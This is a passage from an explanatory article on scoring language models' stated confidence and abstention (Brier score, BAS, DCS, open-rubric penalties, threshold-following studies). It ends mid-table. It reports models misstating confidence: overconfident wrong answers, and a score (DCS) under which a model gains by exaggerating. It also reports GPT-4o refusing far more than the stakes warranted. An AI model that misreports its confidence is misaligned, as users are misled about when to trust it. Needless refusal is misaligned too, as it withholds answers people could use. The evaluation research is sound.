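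### Why stating the true probability pays

The scores above depend only on whether a model answers. If it also states a percentage, each user can apply their own threshold, but this helps only if the percentage is the probability the model really holds. The Brier score rewards a model for reporting that probability. Suppose the model holds a probability *p* and states *q*. Its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

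The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability *q*. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating *p* gives the lowest expected loss. A model that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the loss is the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome, the same model's expected loss is 0.42 if it states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%, so exaggerating improves its score. In a starker example from Levinstein, someone will draw a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, even though one of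 the balls is certain to be drawn.

### A proper score as an average over users

The Brier score is an average of the answer-or-abstain scores. Suppose many users see the same answer with a stated confidence *s*. Each uses the answer only if *s* is above their own threshold *t*, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Multiplying each user's points by 1 − *t* doesn't change any decision, and it makes a right answer worth 1 − *t* points and a wrong one worth −*t*.

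Compare these users with someone who knows in advance whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, everyone with a threshold below *s* uses it and loses *t*. If it is right, everyone with a threshold above *s* ignores it and misses out on 1 − *t*. Twice the average loss is

for a wrong answer, 2 ∫₀ˢ *t* d*t* = *s*²

for a right answer, 2 ∫ₛ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *s*)²

and these are exactly the two cases of the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence, for instance, loses 0.64.

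The result holds for other proper scoring rules too. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that one general method covers both the calculation of every proper scoring rule and the comparison of forecasters in every simple choice between two actions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write a proper score for a yes-or-no event as a weighted mixture:

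score = ∫₀¹ (loss at threshold *t*) × *w*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *w*(*t*) sets how much each threshold counts, and proper scores differ only in these weights. Levinstein matches three common scores to the decisions they suit.

| Score | Thresholds that count most | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | All equally | A bet whose price someone picks at random |
| Log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) | Those near 0 and 1 | Insuring a house against fire, where 1% and 0.01% call for different policies |
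| Spherical (a less common rule) | Those near one half | Cancelling a picnic because of rain |

Many philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake assume that a good measure of it must be proper, but they struggle to explain why, or to say which proper measure is the right one. Levinstein answers that a rational person values a belief for the decisions it will improve. Averaging over those decisions always produces a proper score, and the decisions the person expects to face determine which one. A person may need different scores for different subjects, so by this reasoning a test that mixes film trivia with drug doses should not use the same weights for both.

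The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that this includes thresholds no doctor would use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses this objection and proposes averaging only over a plausible range. The paper tests this on models that predict breast cancer, where guidelines recommend a preventive drug once a woman's risk passes a threshold between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned to a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three models, but its average loss within the range doctors use was about 18% lower than theirs. A tester of a medical chatbot could similarly count only thresholds above 90%.

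Sometimes the weights don't matter. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. For example, a fourth model with 60 right answers, 1 wrong and 39 declined would beat A, B and C at every penalty above zero. Disagreement about the stakes matters only when the curves cross, as they do for A, B and C.

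### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, apply this reasoning to language models. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), published in April 2026, averages the answer-or-abstain score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If a model states a confidence *s*, its answer counts at every threshold up to *s*, and above that the model counts as abstaining. The two possible results are

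for a right answer, ∫₀ˢ 1 d*t* = *s*

for a wrong answer, −∫₀ˢ *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* = *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model's BAS is its average over all questions. The best possible value is 1, and a model that always abstains gets 0. There is no lower limit, because the penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply with confidence. It is 0.19 at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%.

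Wu and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected score under this measure by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states confidence *s*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope, 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), is positive when *s* is below *p* and negative when *s* is above *p*, so the maximum is at *s* = *p*. They prove the same for any other set of weights, as long as every threshold has a positive weight.

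BAS penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. In one example, two models each give one right and one wrong answer. The first states 99.9% confidence in both answers, and the second states 0.1% in both. They have the same Brier score, about 0.50, and the same log loss. But the first model's BAS is −2.45, while the second's is just above zero because hardly anyone would act on its answers.

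Wu and colleagues also write that BAS, unlike the Brier score and log loss, is derived from decisions. The mixture result shows that those scores can be derived from decisions too. BAS is the share of right answers minus a proper score with weights of 1/(1 − *t*), so it differs from them in how heavily it counts users with very high thresholds. One wrong answer can lose 99 points for a user with a threshold of 99%, but only one point for a user with a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues object to a similar average in medicine, where right minus *L* times wrong is called net benefit. The average gives a correct treatment the same value for every patient, even though patients who set different thresholds presumably value the treatment differently.

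The researchers tested 12 models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). Each model had to state its confidence in each answer.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, SimpleQA | 19.4 | 68.1 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2 | 68.8 | −1.26 |
| GPT-4o, AIME | 11.7 | 73.8 | −5.06 |
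| Mistral Small, AIME | 5.0 | 62.5 | −1.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 92.1 | 2.6 | 0.76 |

All 12 models had a BAS above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. A negative BAS means that users with evenly spread thresholds would have done better, on average, by ignoring the model. Llama and Mistral Medium have almost the same accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA, but Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. That difference matters a great deal to cautious users, though it barely affects ECE.

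Log loss does register it, and BAS and log loss were highly correlated across all the models and tests. The models were seldom underconfident, so the asymmetry that distinguishes BAS made little difference. The choice of weights mattered less than the example of A, B and C might suggest. When Wu and colleagues gave more weight to high thresholds, the three models they compared kept the same order on all three tests. The prompt mattered more than the weights. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and scoring the most likely one, raised its BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25 with almost no change in accuracy.

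### The Distributional Correctness Score

BAS needs one stated number for each answer. The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS), which Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, introduced in October 2025, uses the probabilities a model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question, including an added "I don't know". The formula is

DCS = (*l*꜀ × *p*꜀ − *l*ᵥᵥ × *P*ᵥᵥ) × (1 − *p*ᵢ)

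Here *p*꜀ is the probability on the correct option, *P*ᵥᵥ is the total probability on the wrong options, and *p*ᵢ is the probability on "I don't know". The weights *l*꜀ and *l*ᵥᵥ set the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, and both default to 1.

Burns compares two models that each put 40% probability on the correct option. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. A measure based only on the probability of the correct answer would rate them equally, even though the second is less likely to mislead.

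He proves that the default score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, with complete abstention at 0. He also proves that, of two models with the same probability on the correct option, the one that puts more of the remaining probability on "I don't know" and less on wrong options scores higher. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the default score simplifies to *p*꜀² − *P*ᵥᵥ², so moving probability from wrong options to "I don't know" always raises it. He then shows that answering beats abstaining only when confidence exceeds *l*ᵥᵥ / (*l*꜀ + *l*ᵥᵥ), which is the familiar *L* / (1 + *L*) when a right answer earns 1.

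Unlike BAS, DCS is not a proper scoring rule. It discourages guessing below the threshold, but a model above the threshold can raise its expected score by overstating its confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 70% sure of the first. Its expected DCS is 0.16 if it assigns them 70% and 30%, but 0.40 if it assigns 100% to the first.

Burns chose this deliberately. He argues that a factual question has one definite answer, so the model has no frequency to report, and that the aim is trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities. But a model's 70% describes its own knowledge, and we can check whether about 70% of many such answers are right. A user with a threshold of 90% needs to know that figure, and under DCS a model scores best by hiding it.

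Burns tested six small models, each of which can run on a single consumer graphics card, on 12 existing benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, by Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which it got 67.8% right. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Mistral 7B had a net score of almost exactly zero but a DCS of −0.34, because it put a lot of probability on wrong options even when its top choice was right or was "I don't know".

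The score also reflected a preference that accuracy missed. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% of the questions right on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but its DCS was 0.03. That can happen only if the model sometimes ranked "I don't know" first while still favouring the right option over the wrong one. Burns suggests that the model had failed to follow the altered question format.

### Knowledge and honesty in one number

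The main objection to these scores is that they mix a model's knowledge with how honestly it reports its doubt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) treats the two as distinct. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets a better Brier score than one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, even though the second is perfectly calibrated and the first never reports any doubt.

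| Measure | Right 90%, says 100% | Right 60%, says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| BAS, confidence capped at 99.99% (higher is better) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| BAS, confidence capped at 99.9% (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Reliability term of the Brier score (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score after recalibration (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The first model could improve its Brier score to 0.05 by learning enough facts to be right 95% of the time, without becoming more honest.

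BAS reverses the order only because of where it caps confidence. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues treat any confidence above 99.99% as 99.99%. A completely confident wrong answer then loses 8.21 points. With a cap of 99.9%, it would lose 5.91, and the overconfident model would score higher. The cap sets the highest stakes included in the score, so choosing it is also a choice about how heavily to penalize errors.

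A defender of the Brier score can accept all this and say that its ranking is correct. Anyone whose threshold is below 90% is better off with the overconfident model, because nine in ten of its answers are right. Only people who need more than 90% certainty would suffer from believing it. The score measures which model serves users better, which depends largely on what the model knows. This defends the score well as a measure of usefulness, but the defender has conceded that the score alone can't show which model is more honest.

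Testers who want to know that can report the reliability term, the part of the Brier score that measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0.01 for the overconfident model and zero for the calibrated one. But it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that states its average accuracy every time gets a perfect reliability term. ECE has the same flaw, and *CALIBER* (2026) describes ECE as potentially misleading on its own for this reason.

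Reporting the term alone therefore also gives up propriety, since a model can leave out information it has about individual answers without scoring worse. The term also depends on bins, as ECE does. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) split the Brier scores of reasoning models using ten bins, the combined parts differed from the true total by 0.003 to 0.006, because stated percentages varied within each bin. That error is large compared with a difference of 0.01.

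Another reply is to compare a model with a recalibrated version of itself. The tester measures how often the model is right at each level of confidence, replaces the stated confidence with those rates, and scores the same answers again. The change in score is the loss due to miscalibration. For the overconfident model, the Brier score falls from 0.10 to 0.09, while BAS rises from 0.08 to 0.67. Neither score changes for the calibrated model. Unlike the reliability term, this comparison works with any proper score, so the tester can measure the loss from dishonest confidence under whatever stakes they have chosen.

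Flores and colleagues recommend this approach because it puts calibration and discrimination on the same scale. They argue that a tester who reports AUROC and ECE has no principled way to trade one against the other. On their cancer data, one kind of model was slightly worse at discrimination but much better calibrated, and on the common scale the gain outweighed the loss.

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 marked answers from SimpleQA to correct the models' confidence and another 1,000 to test the result. Llama's ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. A model with Llama's accuracy would also get a BAS of about 0.02 by stating 19.4% confidence for every answer. The correction stopped Llama from misleading people, but the improved scores can hide the fact that its confidence was still almost no help in identifying the right answers.

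Recalibration has drawbacks. It needs marked answers, though perhaps not many. For one model, 50 were enough to bring BAS close to its best value, while ten left an ECE of 24%. The correction may fail on questions of a different kind, and people who use the model still get its uncorrected percentages. The comparison also gives testers two numbers instead of one, the loss from miscalibration and the score that remains.

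Neither reply measures honesty in the narrow sense, which is whether the confidence a model states matches its own doubt. A model that says it is sure of a false answer, and would repeat that answer every time, has a poor reliability term and gains a great deal from recalibration, but Yona and colleagues would call its answer an honest mistake.

### Answers that have no price

All these scores need a confidence for each answer and a clear judgment of whether it is right. Even a refusal must be converted to a number before the Brier score can include it. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random guess among four options with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

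Hedging in prose is harder to convert. Even if a tester turns the words into percentages, as Tao and colleagues did, two readers with the same threshold may act differently on the same "probably". The formulas also don't include the reason for a doubt, so they can't reward a reply for telling the user which missing detail would settle the question.

Many useful replies, such as recommendations, are neither right nor wrong, and a medical reply can contain ten true statements yet omit the one warning that mattered. Decision theory covers these cases in principle, because each reply leads to better or worse choices, but a tester would have to work out what each user would have done and what would have happened as a result. HealthBench's physicians instead used their judgement to set points for each criterion, and no single penalty *L* would reproduce those points.

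## The case for stating the cost of errors in the question

Any fixed error penalty suits some users and not others, and a tester can rarely know what people will do with an answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that a test should therefore state its penalty in the question. The tester can then vary the penalty and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

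Their paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, starts from the fact that some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the number of people a lift can carry. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify how much better each is than the next. The net score makes the two differences equal, which suits only people whose threshold is 50%.

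Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions will be scored. To turn a question into a net-score question, for example, they would add "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1" and advise the model to abstain when its confidence is below 50%. To test plain accuracy, they would tell it to make its best guess. Students already adjust this way, guessing more in exams than in everyday life because they know when they are in an exam and how it treats wrong answers.

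The rubric can either penalize errors or give credit for abstentions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*, for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Both versions should lead to the same choices. Kalai and colleagues used the version that gives credit for abstentions because they consider it easier to understand.

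SimpleQA results from two of OpenAI's smaller models show what the added line can do. The table gives these results as percentages of the benchmark's 4,326 questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

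On the bare questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt asks for guesses, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy, so it had scored lower because it declined more, not because it knew less. But a model can obey an instruction to "never abstain" without estimating how likely it is to be right, which every threshold above zero requires.

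### Changing the tests developers already use

Kalai and colleagues want to add rubrics to existing tests instead of creating more hallucination tests, because developers focus most on a few prominent leaderboards. The ten tests they review come from four of these leaderboards and include tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software repair and following instructions. Only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know", and it gives little. Its scale gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

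HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, has questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". One asks which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. But HELM puts these questions on a separate safety leaderboard, not on the general one it features first.

### Four frontier models at four thresholds

Kalai and colleagues tested whether rubrics would change what developers have reason to adopt, using a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers the same question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". They ran this consistency check on all the SimpleQA questions, first without a rubric. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

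| Model | Right, wrong (%) | Right, wrong with the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28 | 61, 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44 | 42, 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47 | 36, 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30 | 34, 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it.

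With rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every threshold. At *t* = 0.5, for example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At *t* = 0, where abstaining earns nothing, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51. This supports their point about incentives, but it is weaker evidence about the models' judgement, because the researchers made that switch themselves.

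The scores without the check test the models more directly. They are on the penalty scale, where a program that always abstains scores zero.

| Model | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

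In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The last column also gives an upper limit on the accuracy of their answers. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If Gemini answered every question, a score of −1.50 means 75% of its answers were right. If it declined some, the share was lower. The same calculation gives at most 80% for each of the other models, although the instructions in the rubric were to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right.

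The models became more cautious when given the rubric. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of the bare questions and to at most 23% at *t* = 0.9. Grok's share fell from 47% to at most 22%. But the rubric adds both a threshold and a mention of abstaining, so the drop may not be due to the threshold alone.

### Wording against threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) separated the two changes. The study used 12 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the 1,000 questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

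Moon used the rubric from the *Nature* experiment, which begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" when *t* is 0.75. On half of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No threshold (%) | *t* = 0.5 (%) | *t* = 0.75 (%) | *t* = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
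| With the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At *t* = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention.

The line both offers a way to abstain and rules out longer replies. Moon tested these separately at *t* = 0.75. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Offering the option therefore seems to matter more than restricting the format. Two paraphrases of the rubric with the same threshold gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

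The stricter threshold didn't raise abstention with or without the line. Abstention with the line was already at 93%, which left little room for a rise, but the stricter threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points even in four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line.

Moon also checked individual questions for reversals. A model that compares a fixed estimate with the threshold may answer a question at 0.5 and decline it at 0.9, but should never do the opposite. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. Random variation could explain some reversals, and the stated threshold might change a model's estimate. Passing this monotonicity test proves little, because a model that always abstains also passes.

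With the extra line, reversals were rare. The models could then have been following the rubric if they gave nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right. That would not be unreasonable for OLMo 3, which got only 32% of the questions concerned right when it had to answer. But it would be far too pessimistic for the group as a whole, because well-calibrated estimates would have let the checkpoints answer 46% of the questions at *t* = 0.5, with 71% of those answers right.

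### Penalties that models ignore

Larger commercial models can also be unresponsive to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a method called RiskEval. The prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer, up to 100 points, but leaves the model to work out how confident it must be to answer. Each model also states its confidence.

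Abstention and stated confidence both stayed almost flat. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%. With a penalty of 10 or more, answering requires at least 91% confidence, so the model should have declined most questions. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. An extra instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Both versions of the prompt also told the models to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged them to answer, though the second version explicitly told them to abstain when they were not confident enough.

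Zong and colleagues found a clue to what models do respond to. Their I-CALM prompts, which had improved GPT-5 mini's calibration, announce a separate payoff for each outcome. If a right answer earns *a*, a wrong one costs *b* and an abstention earns *g*, answering pays only if

*p* > (*b* + *g*) / (*a* + *b*).

GPT-5 mini was tested on PopQA with one payoff at a time multiplied by 100. After each abstention, the model was asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula.

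| Payoffs: right, wrong, abstain | Answer only above | Errors withheld (%) | Right answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48 | 90 |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40 | 94 |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47 | 91 |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never | 78 | 68 |

A hundredfold penalty for errors had almost no effect, while a hundredfold reward for abstaining had a large one. With that reward, the model still gave 68% of the right answers it had, even though an abstention earned 40 times as much as a right answer. Changes in *t* barely affected Moon's models, although *t* is the reward for abstaining in that rubric. Moon suggests that models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward, which would reconcile the two results.

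Zong and colleagues also found that wording had a strong effect. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced Llama 3 8B's coverage to 0.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions under the same instruction.

### Where the decision fails

To follow a rubric, a model must be able to answer the question, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that chance with the stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team from the one behind BAS, tested the comparison by itself. It used payoffs where a wrong answer loses a point and a right answer earns nothing, so refusing is always best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. In a pure guessing game with four boxes and the same payoffs, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently recognize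 that refusing was best, but often failed to do so while also answering a science question.

Splitting the work into three separate prompts raised GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05 when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −8. Two reasoning models also improved, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23, but all three models would still have done better by refusing every question. At low stakes, the separate prompts slightly lowered the average score, because the models kept refusing questions on which even a blind guess would have gained points on average.

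Moon's probe also removes the need for the model to estimate its confidence, but the prompt still includes the question. It shows the model its own earlier answer, states the probability that the answer is correct (for example, 70%), adds the rubric and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold *t* is 0.5 and abstain when *t* is 0.9. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the chance of giving the answer in such cases, then subtracted the change in cases where both thresholds call for the same choice. A model that always follows the threshold scores 1, and a model that ignores it scores 0.

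The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, well below the score of about 0.22 that a model could get by responding gradually around the right thresholds. Without a real question in the prompt, the average rose to 0.182, which agrees with the result of the guessing game. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, could apply a threshold to a probability they were given, and scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the full probe. But they hardly applied one to their own probabilities. With the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

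*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, reports more favourable results for large models. To measure the models' confidence, the researchers first made them choose among four options with no way to abstain. In a later phase, they told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence in it and abstain if the rating was below a stated threshold. According to Moon's summary, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence predicted which questions they declined. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it had no reason to decline any of them. It was far too cautious, whereas the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment weren't cautious enough when the threshold was high.

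### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states useful confidence but doesn't act on it, a separate program can decide when to withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues used their models' stated confidence to withhold every answer whose confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more. They divide each score by 1 + *L*, so that a wrong answer loses at most one point. On that scale, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. None of the ten rose above zero, because their stated confidence was too high.

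Moon corrected for overconfidence before applying the threshold *t*. The program takes the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, recalibrates it on marked answers, and releases the answer only if the result exceeds *t*. This guarantees that the share of questions answered never rises as the threshold rises. The program released 46% of answers at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The program clearly scored better than those models at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to be sure of. At 0.9, its gain was slight if abstentions earn points and larger on the penalty scale.

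The recalibration does not transfer reliably to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of answers at *t* = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had declined every question. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did less harm. How well an external threshold works depends on how closely the questions behind the marked answers match the ones people will ask. An external threshold also changes what the test measures, since the score then reflects both the model and the program.

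### Small models and frontier models

The results disagree most about whether a higher threshold leads to more abstention. Abstention rose with the threshold in nearly all the frontier models' results in the *Nature* experiment, but not in the results for Moon's small models. Moon also tested the final versions of the four small models on 200 questions from a corrected edition of SimpleQA. They scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models had, but none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. A rise of two or three points could easily go undetected in a sample of 200, however.

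Size is only one possible explanation. The ten models in RiskEval include several far more capable than Moon's, yet they barely reacted to the penalty. RiskEval requires the model to derive the threshold, while the rubric in the *Nature* experiment states it. The frontier models may have followed the threshold because they are more capable or because they didn't have to calculate it. The low scores are also ambiguous, since a model can score below zero by ignoring the threshold or by following it with inflated estimates.

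### A curve in place of a number

If the question states the penalty, the tester doesn't have to choose a single one, but each penalty tried produces a separate score, and the models' ranking can change with the penalty. Among the four frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first at *t* = 0, 0.5 and 0.75 but last at 0.9. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last at 0 and 0.5 but first at 0.9.

A tester could average the four scores, but would then have to choose weights again. The ranking can depend on whether the score subtracts points for errors or awards points for abstentions, although the two methods are equivalent at any single threshold. Claude averages higher than Grok when errors lose points (−0.15 against −0.16), but Grok averages higher when abstentions earn them (0.65 against 0.63), because the penalty version gives far more weight to the strictest threshold.

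The scores alone also can't show whether a model adjusts to the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at *t* = 0.75 in Moon's tests, well above the zero for always abstaining. But it declined 40% of questions at 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9, so its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold and just happened to suit 0.75. A tester therefore needs the abstention rate at each threshold and the share of reversals as well as the scores.

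Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test with a hidden rubric is closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry expects the model to recognise the danger of a wrong answer without being given a list of penalties. A model could follow every stated threshold and still misjudge the stakes of a question that doesn't state one.

### An experiment to settle the dispute

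Nobody has run Moon's comparison on current frontier models. A decisive version would use about 1,000 questions, of which each model answers about half correctly, because declining would rarely improve the score of a model that gets nearly everything right. It would test five thresholds between 0.25 and 0.95 with three wordings: the rubric alone, the rubric with the "I abstain" line, and the same stakes expressed as a penalty. Running each prompt five times would separate real reversals from chance. One control would offer abstention without a threshold, and another would require an answer to every question.

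The forced answers allow a stricter check than the abstention rate. Suppose a model answers some questions at *t* = 0.5 but declines them at *t* = 0.75. If it follows the rubric and its estimates are sound, between 50% and 75% of those answers should be right. A model that declines more questions at random as *t* rises would fail this check at most thresholds.

The main runs would take 75,000 replies per model. Kalai and colleagues spent about $2,800 on roughly 173,000 answers and the checks on them, so at their prices the runs would cost about $1,200 per model.

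If abstention rises steadily with the threshold under all three wordings and the withdrawn answers pass the check, open rubrics measure what Kalai and colleagues intend. If abstention changes sharply with the wording but stays flat as the threshold rises, Moon's finding extends to frontier models, and a test that states a single penalty mainly measures how a model reacts to a phrase. If abstention rises with the threshold but by the wrong amount, as it did for GPT-4o, open rubrics are still a fair test, but the models fail it.

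## The case for a weighted composite

An open rubric gives a model a separate score for every penalty the tester tries. But a company has to choose which model to use, and a developer has to choose which version to release. Supporters of a weighted composite would give both of them a single ranking.

Defenders of a composite can argue that people already weigh these measures in their heads. A buyer who chooses a model that answers more questions correctly over one that guesses less has decided how much guessing the extra correct answers are worth, but nobody else can see or dispute that figure. A published formula shows the figure, so a critic can change it and recalculate the ranking. A composite can also include things that are hard to put a value on, such as physicians' ratings of how well a reply handles doubt.

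There is demand for rankings. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that developers and business customers watch the firm's rankings closely.

Governments have used composites for much longer, to compare countries on things like innovation and sustainability. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, explains how to build them. It says people find one index easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, but the index can hide serious failings and invite simplistic conclusions. It compares the work to building a mathematical model, which depends more on craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules.

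### Rescale, weight and add

Higher is better for accuracy but worse for ECE, so the tester has to rescale the measures before adding them up:

composite = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a rescaled measure, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

The imaginary models A, B and C, which led at different error penalties, show what the weights do. The table combines their accuracy with their non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate).

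| Model | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Equal weights | 2:1 for accuracy | 4:1 for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
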